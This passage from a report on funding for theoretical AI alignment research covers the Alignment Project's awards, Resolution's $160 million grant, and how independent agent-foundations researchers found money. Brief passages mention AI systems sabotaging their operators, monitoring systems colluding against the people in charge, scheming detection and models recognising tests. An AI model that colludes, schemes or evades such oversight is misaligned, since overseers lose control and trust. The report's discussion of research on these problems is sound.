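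Many of the questions concern debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue over an answer and a weaker judge picks the winner, in the hope that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. Complexity theorists already study what a checker with little computing power can verify with help from a stronger party it doesn't trust, so they can start with familiar tools.

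The AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* shows how specific the questions get. One starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who doesn't know everything a worker can do. Carroll showed that the safest contract pays the worker a fixed share of output. Suppose the share is one fifth and the worker already has a way to earn 10. The worker will switch to something the employer never thought of only if it also pays at least 10. That requires output of at least 50, so the employer keeps at least 40 whatever the worker does.

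The guarantee fails if the worker can severely harm the employer, for example through sabotage, and nobody can rule that out for a very capable AI. The institute asks what arrangement would be best in that case, given that making harm less likely may also make the AI less useful.

The agenda comes closest to agent foundations in its questions on open-source game theory, although the institute doesn't use the term "agent foundations". This branch of game theory studies players that can read each other's code. Suppose two programs will each cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, which caused trouble for self-rewriting agents, helps these programs cooperate. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P had a proof, each program would eventually find it and cooperate. The programs can prove this implication, "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem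 they can then prove P itself, so both cooperate.

The institute has a practical reason to care about this, since some safety proposals rely on AI systems to monitor one another, and systems that can read each other's code might collude more easily against the people in charge. The institute also asks how to reward a forecaster whose forecast changes the event. Agent foundations researchers would recognise this as a problem about agents that are part of the world they predict.

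The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* area covers how training shapes a model's behavior in new situations. Open Philanthropy included a similar area in its call but was less keen on pure theory. The UK institute told applicants it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies. It would also consider projects outside its listed areas, so someone working on reflective stability could have applied by arguing that a safe AI needs goals that survive self-modification.

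### From 800 applications to 60 awards

The Alignment Project's first application was a little longer than Open Philanthropy's. It allowed up to 500 words for the problem, 500 for the timetable and results, and 200 for the budget, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The institute's researchers judged each proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver.

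According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute had planned to announce its shortlist about a week after the deadline, which would have left little time for difficult mathematics. It shortlisted 101 proposals and assigned each applicant an in-house expert, called a research sponsor, who spent several weeks helping to improve the full application. Sponsors had no vote in the final assessment because the institute didn't want them championing their own applicants. Outside reviewers and a board assessed the full proposals, and the fund's backers could each apply their own criteria as well.

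The institute chose 60 projects in eight countries, or about 7.5 percent of the applications. Even in its leanest period, the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19.3 percent. But the Alignment Project's awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000 ($600,000), roughly sixteen times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant.

A successful proposal had to pass all five criteria, whereas one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to win a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Research on self-modifying agents should do well on innovation, and a good applicant could make a case for its relevance.

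Feasibility would be harder to show, because the institute wanted a realistic plan for reaching the project's goals on time and recommended that projects last six to 24 months. A theorist couldn't honestly promise to prove a particular theorem by a particular month. Actionability would probably be harder still. A theorist could promise a paper, which counted as an output, but the institute also looked for a route to practical use and some attention to what industry or regulators need.

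### Applying without an employer

The AI Security Institute gave independent researchers confusing advice. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), it welcomed them, said it had no preference between large teams and individuals, and expected to pair most of them with an organisation that would manage the grant. But the same document required every lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, which ruled out most doctoral students. The application form also asked for an organisation's name and registration number.

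The institute may have meant to find hosts for promising individuals case by case. But it didn't publish its welcome to them until 13 August 2025, four weeks before applications closed. By then, anyone who had read the eligibility rules might reasonably have given up.

The payment terms also suited institutions better than individuals. The institute paid monthly in arrears, after recipients had reported on their milestones, and paid in advance only in exceptional cases. An individual would need savings to get by until the money arrived, while a university can easily cover a researcher's salary in the meantime.

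Independent researchers could get around the employment rule by joining someone else's project, since collaborators didn't have to belong to the host organisation and could work as consultants. For example, a professor could lead a project and pay an independent theorist from the grant. But the professor's institution would control the money, and the theorist would have to work on the agreed project. The theorist would also not appear in a list of lead recipients.

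The institute's older Challenge Fund was less flexible. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI security. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* invites applications from researchers at academic institutions and nonprofits.

### Who won the awards

Ten of the 60 awards have public descriptions detailed enough to classify. The institute's announcement describes three. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, both involving the management science and engineering department. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supports, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen describes its own award.

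| Lead researchers or organisation | Institution | Subject | Main type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Yale and MIT | Economic theory of incentives and information for controlling AI | Theory |
| Ben Van Roy | Stanford | A mathematical model of misalignment | Theory |
| John Duchi | Stanford | Data needed to capture honest human preferences | Theory, probably |
| Zhijing Jin | Toronto | Game-theoretic safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | Theory |
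| Linglong Kong | Alberta | Statistics of correcting bad behaviour by further training | Theory, probably |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Stanford | A training method with more predictable results | Theory and experiment |
| Bei Jiang | Alberta | Statistical estimates of very rare failures | Theory and experiment |
| Yonatan Kahn | Toronto | Simulated physics data for testing theories of learning | Theory and experiment |
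| LawZero | Nonprofit | "Scientist AI", designed to be safe | Building a system |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute | Whether models can tell when someone is testing them | Experiment |

Five of the ten projects are mainly theoretical, and three others combine theory with experiments. Jiang's project is close to the rare-failure research that Open Philanthropy had starred.

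Van Roy's comes nearest to agent foundations. It aims for a general mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned AI system capable of causing a catastrophe. If the model turns out to be mostly about how an agent acquires goals, it could arguably belong in the narrow count, but a model of the training process would belong only in the broad one. LawZero also has an interest in agency, since it trains one part of its system, which checks hypotheses, to be as little like an agent as possible. Its main aim is to build a working system, however, so it fits neither count well. (Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, is also an adviser to the Alignment Project, whose rules provide for conflicts of interest.)

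None of the ten awards clearly belongs in the narrow count, and none of their lead researchers appears among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's agent foundations grantees. Nine went to universities or research institutes and one to a nonprofit. This doesn't rule out awards to independent researchers, because universities are more likely than people working alone to announce their grants. The employment rule is better evidence that such awards were rare.

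The fund was almost certainly a large gain for theory as a whole. If only ten of the 60 awards were theoretical and they were of average size, they would total about $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's broad count for 2025 was $4.1 million, including pledges that depended on other donors. The actual total for the ten awards could be lower, because each Canadian project gets only $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year.

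### OpenAI's gift and the second round

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund, for reasons many agent foundations researchers would accept. It thought AI companies were best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. It wanted people outside the companies to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, including ones that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable AI.

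The argument had no effect on which projects won, because OpenAI left the existing selection process alone. Its money funded more of the proposals that had already passed review, perhaps a dozen at the average grant size. A theorist whom the institute had rejected in the first stage gained nothing. The gift would have helped agent foundations more if OpenAI had reserved part of it for the foundational work it described, though OpenAI would then have needed someone able to judge that work.

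In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of Alignment Project funding that summer. By August the AI Security Institute had written on its web page, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. The change may be partly because researchers from the team that ran the fund left to start Resolution, a nonprofit.

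The first awards were large, but the change means a researcher whose project ends in 2027 can't assume the fund will still exist to renew the award. Newcomers who spent the spring preparing for the second round had to look for funding elsewhere.

### Other public and company money

Several of the Alignment Project's backers also support research through their own programmes. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, runs one called Safeguarded AI. The AI Security Institute says it combines AI, mathematical modelling and formal methods, and aims to produce systems with numerical safety guarantees for a particular use.

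Roughly, people write a mathematical model of the setting and a limit on acceptable harm, and a computer then checks a proof that the AI's actions stay within the limit. The proof is only as good as the model, so it would not cover a danger that the model leaves out. Much of this work is theoretical, but it mostly belongs in the broad count because it tries to guarantee a system's behavior without first explaining the system's goals.

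ARIA is also a partner in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, along with Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind. The call is for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents, run by different people and companies, interact. These risks include collusion, conflict and "emergent agency", which roughly means that a group of systems starts to act like a single agent. Studying emergent agency would require some account of what makes something an agent, so the topic suits agent foundations research.

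Applicants could request up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million, over one or two years. The lower range would comfortably cover one theorist's salary. Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders planned to decide that autumn. Even if the call funded several theorists of agency, they would be studying groups of AI systems, which is only one part of the field.

Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, had already given more than $10 million to 27 projects through its own safety programme when it joined the Alignment Project. Its list of funded researchers includes Yarin Gal of Oxford and Nicolas Flammarion of EPFL in Lausanne under the heading "Science of Trustworthy AI". Flammarion works on the theory of machine learning, so this money too can go to theorists with university posts. The list also includes Surya Ganguli, one of the Alignment Project's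 Stanford recipients, under a separate programme.

The AI Safety Fund, run by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, offers theorists much less. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients, who had answered calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. Apollo Research, for instance, won a grant to build monitors that detect scheming from an AI agent's outward behaviour. A theorist of idealised agents would have had trouble fitting a proposal to any of the four subjects.

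### Theory inside universities

The known awards suggest that governments and companies fund theory mainly through people who already have academic jobs. Bergemann and Morris both hold named chairs and would be paid whether or not they studied AI. A grant lets them spend time on alignment and hire students and postdoctoral researchers. This probably increases the number of people working on theory, but someone who lost a stipend in 2023, or a job at MIRI in 2024, doesn't get an income back unless one of these projects hires them.

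Established academics can also get money from several funders. Andriushchenko, for example, shares an Alignment Project award and has the $1 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

There are decent reasons to fund theory this way. Governments have to account for public money, and universities already have staff to handle contracts, audits and payroll. Outsiders may also bring better tools. An economist who has spent decades on incentives might make faster progress on Carroll's problem than an alignment researcher who has to learn the subject first. Professors can also keep working on a problem after a grant ends, which the recipient of a six-month stipend often can't.

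Academics tend to choose alignment problems that suit the methods they already use. Many academics in game theory, statistics and learning theory could apply. Very few university departments employ anyone to study whether an agent would keep its goals while rewriting itself, so a fund that recruits theorists from universities will find few who work on that question.

Agent foundations researchers don't need to become professors to qualify, however. The Alignment Project accepted applications from registered nonprofits, and a small one with one or two employees could have met the £50,000 minimum. The researchers who left MIRI in June 2024 had no nonprofit of their own, but if they had set one up by summer 2025, it could have applied as the host and employed them.

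## The $160 million grant to Resolution in 2026

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit for theoretical and experimental alignment research that had launched in June. By early September Resolution had an agent foundations team of five, including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who had left MIRI when it ended its own team in 2024. The field therefore had a salaried group of this kind again. But the five researchers probably account for only a few percent of the money, and there is no public sign yet that any of it has reached independent researchers.

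### Two groups with matching gaps

Resolution's founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to neural networks. They first called the organisation Sequent. Clark (2026) described its plan in *Import AI 461* as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, leads the research. Daniel Murfet, another founder, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Resolution is based mainly in Berkeley and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

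The two groups' work was complementary. Timaeus studies how training shapes a network, which might show when and how to intervene, but not what behaviour to aim for. The institute's team worked on methods such as debate, which could supply that aim. Game theory might show that two debating AI systems have a safe equilibrium, a point at which neither gains by changing its strategy. That result helps only if training reaches the equilibrium, and learning theory might show whether it does. Resolution argues that if superintelligence is only a few years away, separate groups sharing ideas every six months would have very few exchanges before it arrived.

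Manifund (2026) reports that four of its regrantors gave Timaeus its initial funding, $143,000, in August 2023, near the worst point of the funding shortage. Manifund calculates that if those grants had been an investment, the stake would now be worth 53 times as much, or $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has ever budgeted for regranting. The calculation measures how much money Timaeus's successor raised, not how useful its research was. Still, Timaeus is a good example of a theory group that a large donor could back in 2026 only because small donors had backed it in 2023.

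### The terms

Pirate Wires (2026) dates the announcement to the week of 10 July. According to Resolution, $108 million of the grant is a base and the other $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its computing needs, so almost a third of the grant may not be paid. The base includes a small budget for regranting.

Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, so the talks must have begun by late May, before Resolution had launched. The founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and the base alone falls within that range. The grant, which Coefficient Giving calls its largest ever for AI safety, is slightly more than the $157 million its technical safety team spread over more than 200 grants in 2025.

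Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's only funder for now, so the theorists there depend on one donor, as MIRI's largely did in 2020. Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several donors once it has shown that partly automated research works.

The announcement gives no timeline for spending the money. As an illustration, if 60 people spent the base amount over three years, it would come to $600,000 per person per year, about three times what Garrabrant cost MIRI in 2023. Much of the difference would go to computing, though Resolution also promises to pay well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, but less than the leading AI companies do when their shares are included.

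### Why theory might now move faster

Resolution considers most of the AI companies' alignment methods reactive. These methods work, but they give little insight into when they will fail. A model that behaves well in a test might behave differently on a long real-world task, and Resolution wants principled reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system.

One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training and data. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some algorithms that learn from rewards, but not for neural networks. Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks either. It plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

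Work like this is slow, which is why MIRI gave up on agent foundations. Resolution hopes to use AI to speed up the work. Coding agents improved rapidly from late 2025, so they can now run many experiments. AI models had also begun to produce new mathematics by mid-2026, including a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry.

Cheap research creates a new difficulty, because somebody has to sort real progress from things that only look like progress. Resolution argues that theory helps with this. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are sound, and experiments approve all the sound ones but also 5 percent of the bad ones. About 50 bad ideas then survive alongside the 10 good ones. If a theoretical check also lets through 5 percent of bad ideas, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the experiments, only two or three bad ideas survive both.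 (The figures are invented.)

If a theorem and an experiment rest on the same wrong assumption, however, the second check adds little. Resolution seems aware of this weakness, since it expects its theories to be simplified and says that even a formal proof would leave something worth testing.

The best evidence so far comes from Resolution's own work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how a Resolution researcher used AI agents to formalise the resolution of singularities, a theorem from geometry that singular learning theory relies on. Formalising a proof means writing it so that a computer can check every step. The researcher and the agents first wrote a short plan for people to read and a 112-page plan that broke the existing proof into tiny steps. One agent then ran the project, assigning others to do the mathematics, write the code and check that the work stayed on track. The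 project took about a week and produced some 600,000 lines in the proof language Lean.

Using the AI cost about $135,000, more than the $103,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for agent foundations in all of 2024. If automation becomes a normal part of the work, theory will no longer be cheap to fund, and a theorist on a stipend of $6,000 or $8,000 a month will struggle to keep up with one at Resolution.

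Resolution says it has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory. This is good evidence that AI can speed up theory when people already know what they want to prove. It is weaker evidence that AI can speed up agent foundations, where much of the work is deciding what to prove. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Nobody could have written a 112-page plan for the tiling problem in 2013, because the main difficulty was finding a sensible account of what it means for an agent to trust its later self.

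### The founders' doubts

The founders acknowledge that they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they are pursuing several at once. No theory nonprofit has yet changed how companies train their largest models, and the founders think doing so within two or three years would be immensely hard.

They are also unsure whether automation will work in time, even if the AI systems aren't working against them. Today's models are worse than the best human researchers at judging which questions are worth asking. Where research depends on that judgement, some of the models' mistakes will be very hard to catch. Resolution's partial remedy is to have experienced people make many such choices and use the record to improve the models' judgement.

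If the research finds mainly obstacles, Resolution plans to publicise them. The founders chose not to join an AI company partly because it would be harder to raise the alarm from inside one. They also thought that safety research at the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

### A team in the MIRI tradition

At its launch, Resolution listed agent foundations among its interests but made no commitment to pursue it. The list grouped it under game theory with mechanism design (the design of rules and incentives) and open-source game theory. Resolution said that only some of the listed areas would become research divisions at first, depending on which research directors joined.

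Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* settled the question within about three months. The team consists of Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni, and it intends to continue research in the spirit of MIRI's former team. One project, on trust and legitimacy, is related to *Understanding Trust*, Demski's earlier work on tiling. In other projects, the team is seeking a better account of concepts and better foundations for game theory.

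Gillen thinks that agent foundations, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying or stopping the race towards it generally matters more. MIRI's leaders held similar beliefs and concluded that they should stop the work and put their money elsewhere, but Gillen still sees value in gradually building up the knowledge that alignment will require. The researchers haven't found a new answer to MIRI's objection, but their new employer is more hopeful about the timing, mainly because it expects so much of automation.

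Gillen isn't sure how much AI will help, but considers it worth trying. Tools for automating alignment research could also help automate the development of more powerful AI, leaving less time for safety work. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will use existing AI as well as it can without doing research that makes AI generally more capable. Even so, the team doesn't want people to think that by joining Resolution it endorses everything else there.

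The team and its employer, Resolution, could also come to want different things. Resolution hopes to apply ideas from ambitious programmes such as agent foundations to existing language models. Gillen wants to protect curiosity, because researchers without it tend to drift away from the most fundamental confusions. Both would welcome a good result on language models, but Resolution might lose patience if the team spent a year studying the nature of concepts and produced nothing to apply.

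Resolution's structure offers the team some protection because research directors have substantial autonomy over the direction, culture and hiring of their areas, although they report to Irving. The new team needs to keep the support of Irving and, for now, of Coefficient Giving, as the team at MIRI depended on Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

An employer also has to consider how a researcher will affect future colleagues, which matters less to a fund that pays someone to work alone. Resolution offered another researcher a job in agent foundations and then withdrew the offer. By the researcher's account, its leaders feared that the researcher's public political opinions would make it harder to recruit others. The researcher took this as a bad sign for open-ended thinking at Resolution, while some online commenters thought the fear was reasonable.

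### How much of the money counts

Most of Resolution's work is on subjects other than agent foundations, so we can learn almost nothing about that field's funding by comparing the whole $160 million with the $1.667 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended under the narrow count in 2025, although the grant is 96 times as large. The broad count can't fairly include the full amount either, because Resolution will also run experiments and buy a great deal of computing.

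The five researchers' pay is a better starting point for estimating the narrow share. Resolution hasn't published their pay, but Astera's *Senior Research Scientist*, a job advertisement for the theory group Simplex, lists a salary of $180,000 to $400,000 a year in Emeryville, next to Berkeley. At those rates, five people would earn $0.9 million to $2 million a year, roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to the field in 2025. Over three years, their pay would come to 3 to 6 percent of Resolution's base. Computing and new recruits would raise the figure.

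Some of Resolution's money replaces earlier grants. Eisenstat's programme received $593,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, more than any other agent foundations recipient. If Resolution's money replaces that grant, the field gains a net $0.3 million to $1.4 million a year, approximately. This would still be a large increase for such a small field, and it gives researchers salaries and colleagues instead of requiring them to reapply for funding every six or twelve months.

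### Newcomers and people outside

The founders warned at the launch that experienced researchers were scarce and that Resolution might recruit them away from other groups. This has happened to some extent, as Timaeus has merged into Resolution and the field's largest grantee of 2025 has joined its staff. These researchers may do better work together, but a donor who wants to support agent foundations outside Resolution now has fewer established people to choose from.

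Resolution also said that it had no plans to recruit or develop researchers who still needed much mentoring, and that this might reduce their opportunities. It regretted this because new ideas become more valuable when machines can do the routine work, and young researchers have historically supplied many of them. It asked for suggestions, such as postdoc-style positions. Agent foundations may be an exception, because Gillen plans to hire interns and junior researchers after recruiting more experienced ones. In September 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* also listed a job for a philosopher at Resolution. The job could suit a philosopher who works on agency, although Resolution wanted research that leads to testable claims.

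Independent researchers are more likely to benefit from the regranting budget, which Resolution intends for good alignment research elsewhere and for community-wide services. Resolution has not published the budget's size. If it were only 1 percent of the base, it could pay ten people about $100,000 each for a year.

Resolution doesn't appear to have announced any regrants, and the programme may still be taking shape. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, a page about one founder's mentoring, lists "launching or revamping" a grantmaking or fellowship programme among possible projects. Holness-Tofts is also interested in very large bounties for research that proves valuable. A bounty would suit a theorist whose plans are hard to judge in advance, but it wouldn't provide an income during the years of research before a result.

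### Other theory groups are growing

Like Resolution, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) employs theorists and is expanding. It had five full-time researchers in August 2025. A former leader has since returned as executive director and expects ARC to grow rapidly. ARC hopes to use its mathematical explanations of neural networks to detect and then address misalignment.

Simplex, which belongs to the Astera Institute, is hiring as well. Astera's *Research Scientist* puts the institute's endowment at more than $3 billion, so Simplex can probably plan further ahead than groups that depend on the next round of grants. Simplex also invites applicants with unusual backgrounds, which may include people who have worked outside universities.

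The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers. Cryptographers know how to turn a vague aim into an exact definition and then build something that provably meets it. RESI wants to do the same for AI safety. It also wants to find out which guarantees still hold when people combine AI models, tools and institutions into larger systems, and to prove which guarantees are impossible. Agent foundations researchers work in a similar style, but RESI focuses more on designing safe systems than on the nature of agents.

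All three groups belong only in the broad count, if at all. Together with Resolution, they give theorists a choice of employers that theorists hardly had in 2023. They are more useful to researchers who can explain a neural network or design a protocol than to those who want to study idealised agents.

### Donors who may come next

Coefficient Giving is spending so much in 2026 partly because it expects other donors to follow. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it believes that money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years. It wants the field to be ready for a wave of new philanthropy, though it doesn't know how large it will be or when it will come.

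If its early work succeeds, Resolution would like to raise at least ten times its original target. It names the OpenAI Foundation and people who become rich when Anthropic goes public as the likely sources. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that new money could reach $40 billion a year, but that it depends on two stock market listings. For comparison, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. Even a tiny fraction of the new money would transform agent foundations, but the field has previously made plans around wealth that existed only on paper, including FTX's.

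Apart from OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, no large gift to theory from either source appears to be public. Smaller gifts could come sooner. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies and knew which projects were good but couldn't easily sell their shares. Now that more of them can, Manifund is asking them to pay for part of their own regranting budgets. It wants at least $2 million for 2026, with starting budgets of about $100,000 each. An employee who believed in agent foundations could support an independent theorist for a year with a budget of that size.

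## What researchers say about finding money

In late 2024, about half a year after leaving MIRI, Abram Demski found a private donor willing to give about $100,000. He needed roughly six more months to work out how to receive it. Hardly any of this appears in funders' grant lists, so the best evidence of how researchers supported themselves between employers is their own writing.

### Demski between MIRI and Resolution

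Demski had no funding and had already lost much of his research time to applications when he wrote on 8 August 2024 that he was mostly taking a break from worrying about money, partly for his sanity. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on with agent foundations. He set up a Patreon page, where supporters pay monthly. He didn't expect to live on it, but he preferred taking money from people who valued the work to continually justifying it in applications.

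His readers thought he was asking for too little. With a top tier of $50 a month, he would have needed hundreds of supporters to make a salary. He added a $500 tier, someone promptly took it, and readers urged him to offer $1,000 and $5,000 tiers as well. By the end of the year, the page brought in about $2,000 a month.

Demski described his other attempts in a funding request he drafted for the regranting platform Manifund in December 2024. He had applied that summer to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave him a $10,000 speculation grant but then turned down his application, and the Long-Term Future Fund still hadn't given him a definite answer. If Patreon paid $2,000 a month from August, he had raised about $20,000 in the half-year after he left MIRI.

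He wanted $144,000 for 2025. Of that, $124,800 was for a year of full-time work at $60 an hour, though he could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere. The other $19,200 was for health insurance for himself and a dependent. His office was taking up half of his bedroom, and he thought he could manage on $100,000 with some compromises.

Demski found his donor before he posted the request. Tax questions then delayed the transfer, and he paid lawyers for advice before deciding to send the money through Manifund. A reader had suggested Manifund under his August post because American donors could then deduct their gifts from tax.

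In January 2026 Demski reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update* that grants and donations had covered 2025 and would cover 2026. He was starting to raise money for 2027. By then he had published a second paper on trust between agents, which he called an incremental improvement on the earlier one. Two of the four people he mentored in 2025 became co-authors of the earlier paper, so the money also brought newcomers into the field. By September 2026 he had a salary again, at Resolution.

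The Survival and Flourishing Fund refused Demski's application. Its tables don't name him, so a reader might assume that he never applied or didn't need the money. The tables also omit the $10,000 he did receive.

Scott Garrabrant's income after MIRI is harder to trace. If MIRI's 2024 payments to him included severance, and the rest of the team received something similar, their first months after leaving were easier than Demski's fundraising suggests.

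### AFFINE and the search for a shared home

In June 2024, supporters of the MIRI team hoped that an umbrella organisation would take in its members. Someone helping to run AFFINE later commented under MIRI's newsletter from that month that AFFINE had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but had received only "relatively small amounts". It still seemed to the commenter that individuals would have to apply separately, but they hoped that a more structured organisation would appear, or that someone would join AFFINE and make it a better home.

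The fund's 2025 table lists two AFFINE grants totaling $244,000. If the commenter meant those, "small" is fair. At the rate Demski had asked for, they would have covered 1.7 researchers for a year, with nothing left for a manager. Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's list shows that the smaller grant went through a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, so AFFINE also didn't have charitable status to offer its members, at least for that grant.

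*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises the fund overall but finds its process better suited to organisations than to individuals. In the same round, however, John Wentworth alone received more than both AFFINE grants together, and Sam Eisenstat's programme received more than twice as much as AFFINE. Evaluators were evidently more willing to fund a researcher they knew than an organisation without a settled leader or agenda. AFFINE probably needed a leader before it could raise the money it would use to attract one.

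By 2026 AFFINE was the name of a month-long seminar for newcomers. The first one took place in the Czech Republic with thirty participants, and its mentors included Demski and Vanessa Kosoy. In their retrospective, *AFFINE*, the organisers argue that funding and status go to work whose value outsiders can quickly see. Most training programmes also require results within months. A newcomer can meet that deadline only by accepting an existing framing of the problem, so some people who could do foundational work end up on easier questions.

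The organisers' own participants behaved as this argument predicts. The organisers told them that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants didn't believe it and tried to produce whatever they thought the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to tell them outright not to attempt anything they could make significant headway on in a month. Participants later gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it, though this is little evidence of whether any of them will find paid work on theory.

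In Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, the three organisers ask for enough to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months. They would use the time to prepare another seminar, planned for January, and a longer fellowship. A permanent hub that supports research organisations is still a long-term aim.

Two of the three, Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer, come from Orthogonal, which received more money in 2023 than any other agent foundations group in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table. Leake's *Orthogonal*, the announcement of its founding, says that several researchers intended to work there full-time and that Leake hoped to add a fellowship if there was enough funding. People may accept low pay to organise an event for many reasons, so the request doesn't prove that Orthogonal ran out of money. But it does show that members of a group that received a large grant in 2023 were asking for a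 very small one three years later.

### Wentworth, Kosoy and Altair

Wentworth has had the steadiest support of anyone whose account and grants can be compared. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, which Wentworth wrote before funding became harder to get, describes an income of about $90,000 a year and complete freedom to choose topics. Each grant application took about a day to write, and an answer usually came within a month. In 2024, Demski waited at least four months without getting an answer from the Long-Term Future Fund.

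Wentworth's later posts are much gloomier. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* warned in July 2023 that grantmakers were short of money, and *The Field of AI Alignment* said in December 2024 that the hope of faster progress was "basically dead". But Wentworth's own grants continued through the shortage, and each was larger than the last. The posts may be right that other researchers were struggling, but they are poor evidence about Wentworth's own finances.

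Kosoy also found support, though from many places. Kosoy reports in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a request for money to hire a third researcher, that the two-person group CORAL spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from the British agency ARIA, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and one of them, chosen at random, decides where all the money goes.

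The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 for CORAL in 2025. Even if CORAL spent it all in the year Kosoy describes, the money covered only 35 percent of that year's costs. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy personally, so a search for CORAL would miss their grants. Someone who combined the funders' grant lists without knowing this could also count Kosoy and CORAL as separate recipients.

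The request for a third researcher raised nothing and drew no comments. Donors may have rejected it, but it's just as possible that few of them saw it. The Long-Term Future Fund has pointed out that there is no guarantee any donor will evaluate a particular project on Manifund.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Alex Altair $60,000, which paid for a small agent foundations fellowship that started in late 2024. According to *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, four fellows had earned about $24,000 between them by mid-February 2025, for roughly 1,000 hours of research at $25 an hour. A grant list would show one recipient, although the money had paid four people part-time.

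Altair was not sure how to report a salary. The fund had allowed Altair to keep the entire grant as pay, and the money had arrived in a personal bank account. But Altair expected to have spent about $60,000 on the fellowship by the end of a planned extension, and had paid one future fellow out of pocket before the grant came through. Altair may therefore have had little or no income from the grant.

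Altair most wanted enough money to hire people full-time for at least a year, and ARIA soon supplied it. Altair's group, now called Dovetail, then offered places to roughly four to six people for ten weeks each, with some extensions to a full year (Dovetail, 2025). The pay was equivalent to £36,000 (about $48,000) a year, which is slightly less per hour than earlier fellows got, but the work could last much longer.

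The extra time matters because newcomers need about six weeks to learn enough of the subject to see what the research problems are, which leaves a ten-week fellow about four weeks. Dovetail doesn't expect results that soon, so it asks these fellows only for some kind of write-up.

Dovetail was recruiting again in April 2026, when the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) carried a notice that mentioned funding from ARIA. In the 2025 notice, people in Britain were especially welcome. By 2026 only they could apply, according to *Research Fellowship (2026)*. ARIA's support for CORAL and Dovetail shows that public money reached agent foundations after 2023, but in Dovetail's case it mainly helped mathematicians who already lived in Britain.

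### Newcomers, and people who left

People without a reputation ask for much smaller amounts. On Manifund, *Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA* proposes to extend Kosoy's work by finding a better measure of how simple a hypothesis is. The standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given description, and no algorithm can calculate it in every case. A measure that can be calculated might help people predict what an AI agent will learn.

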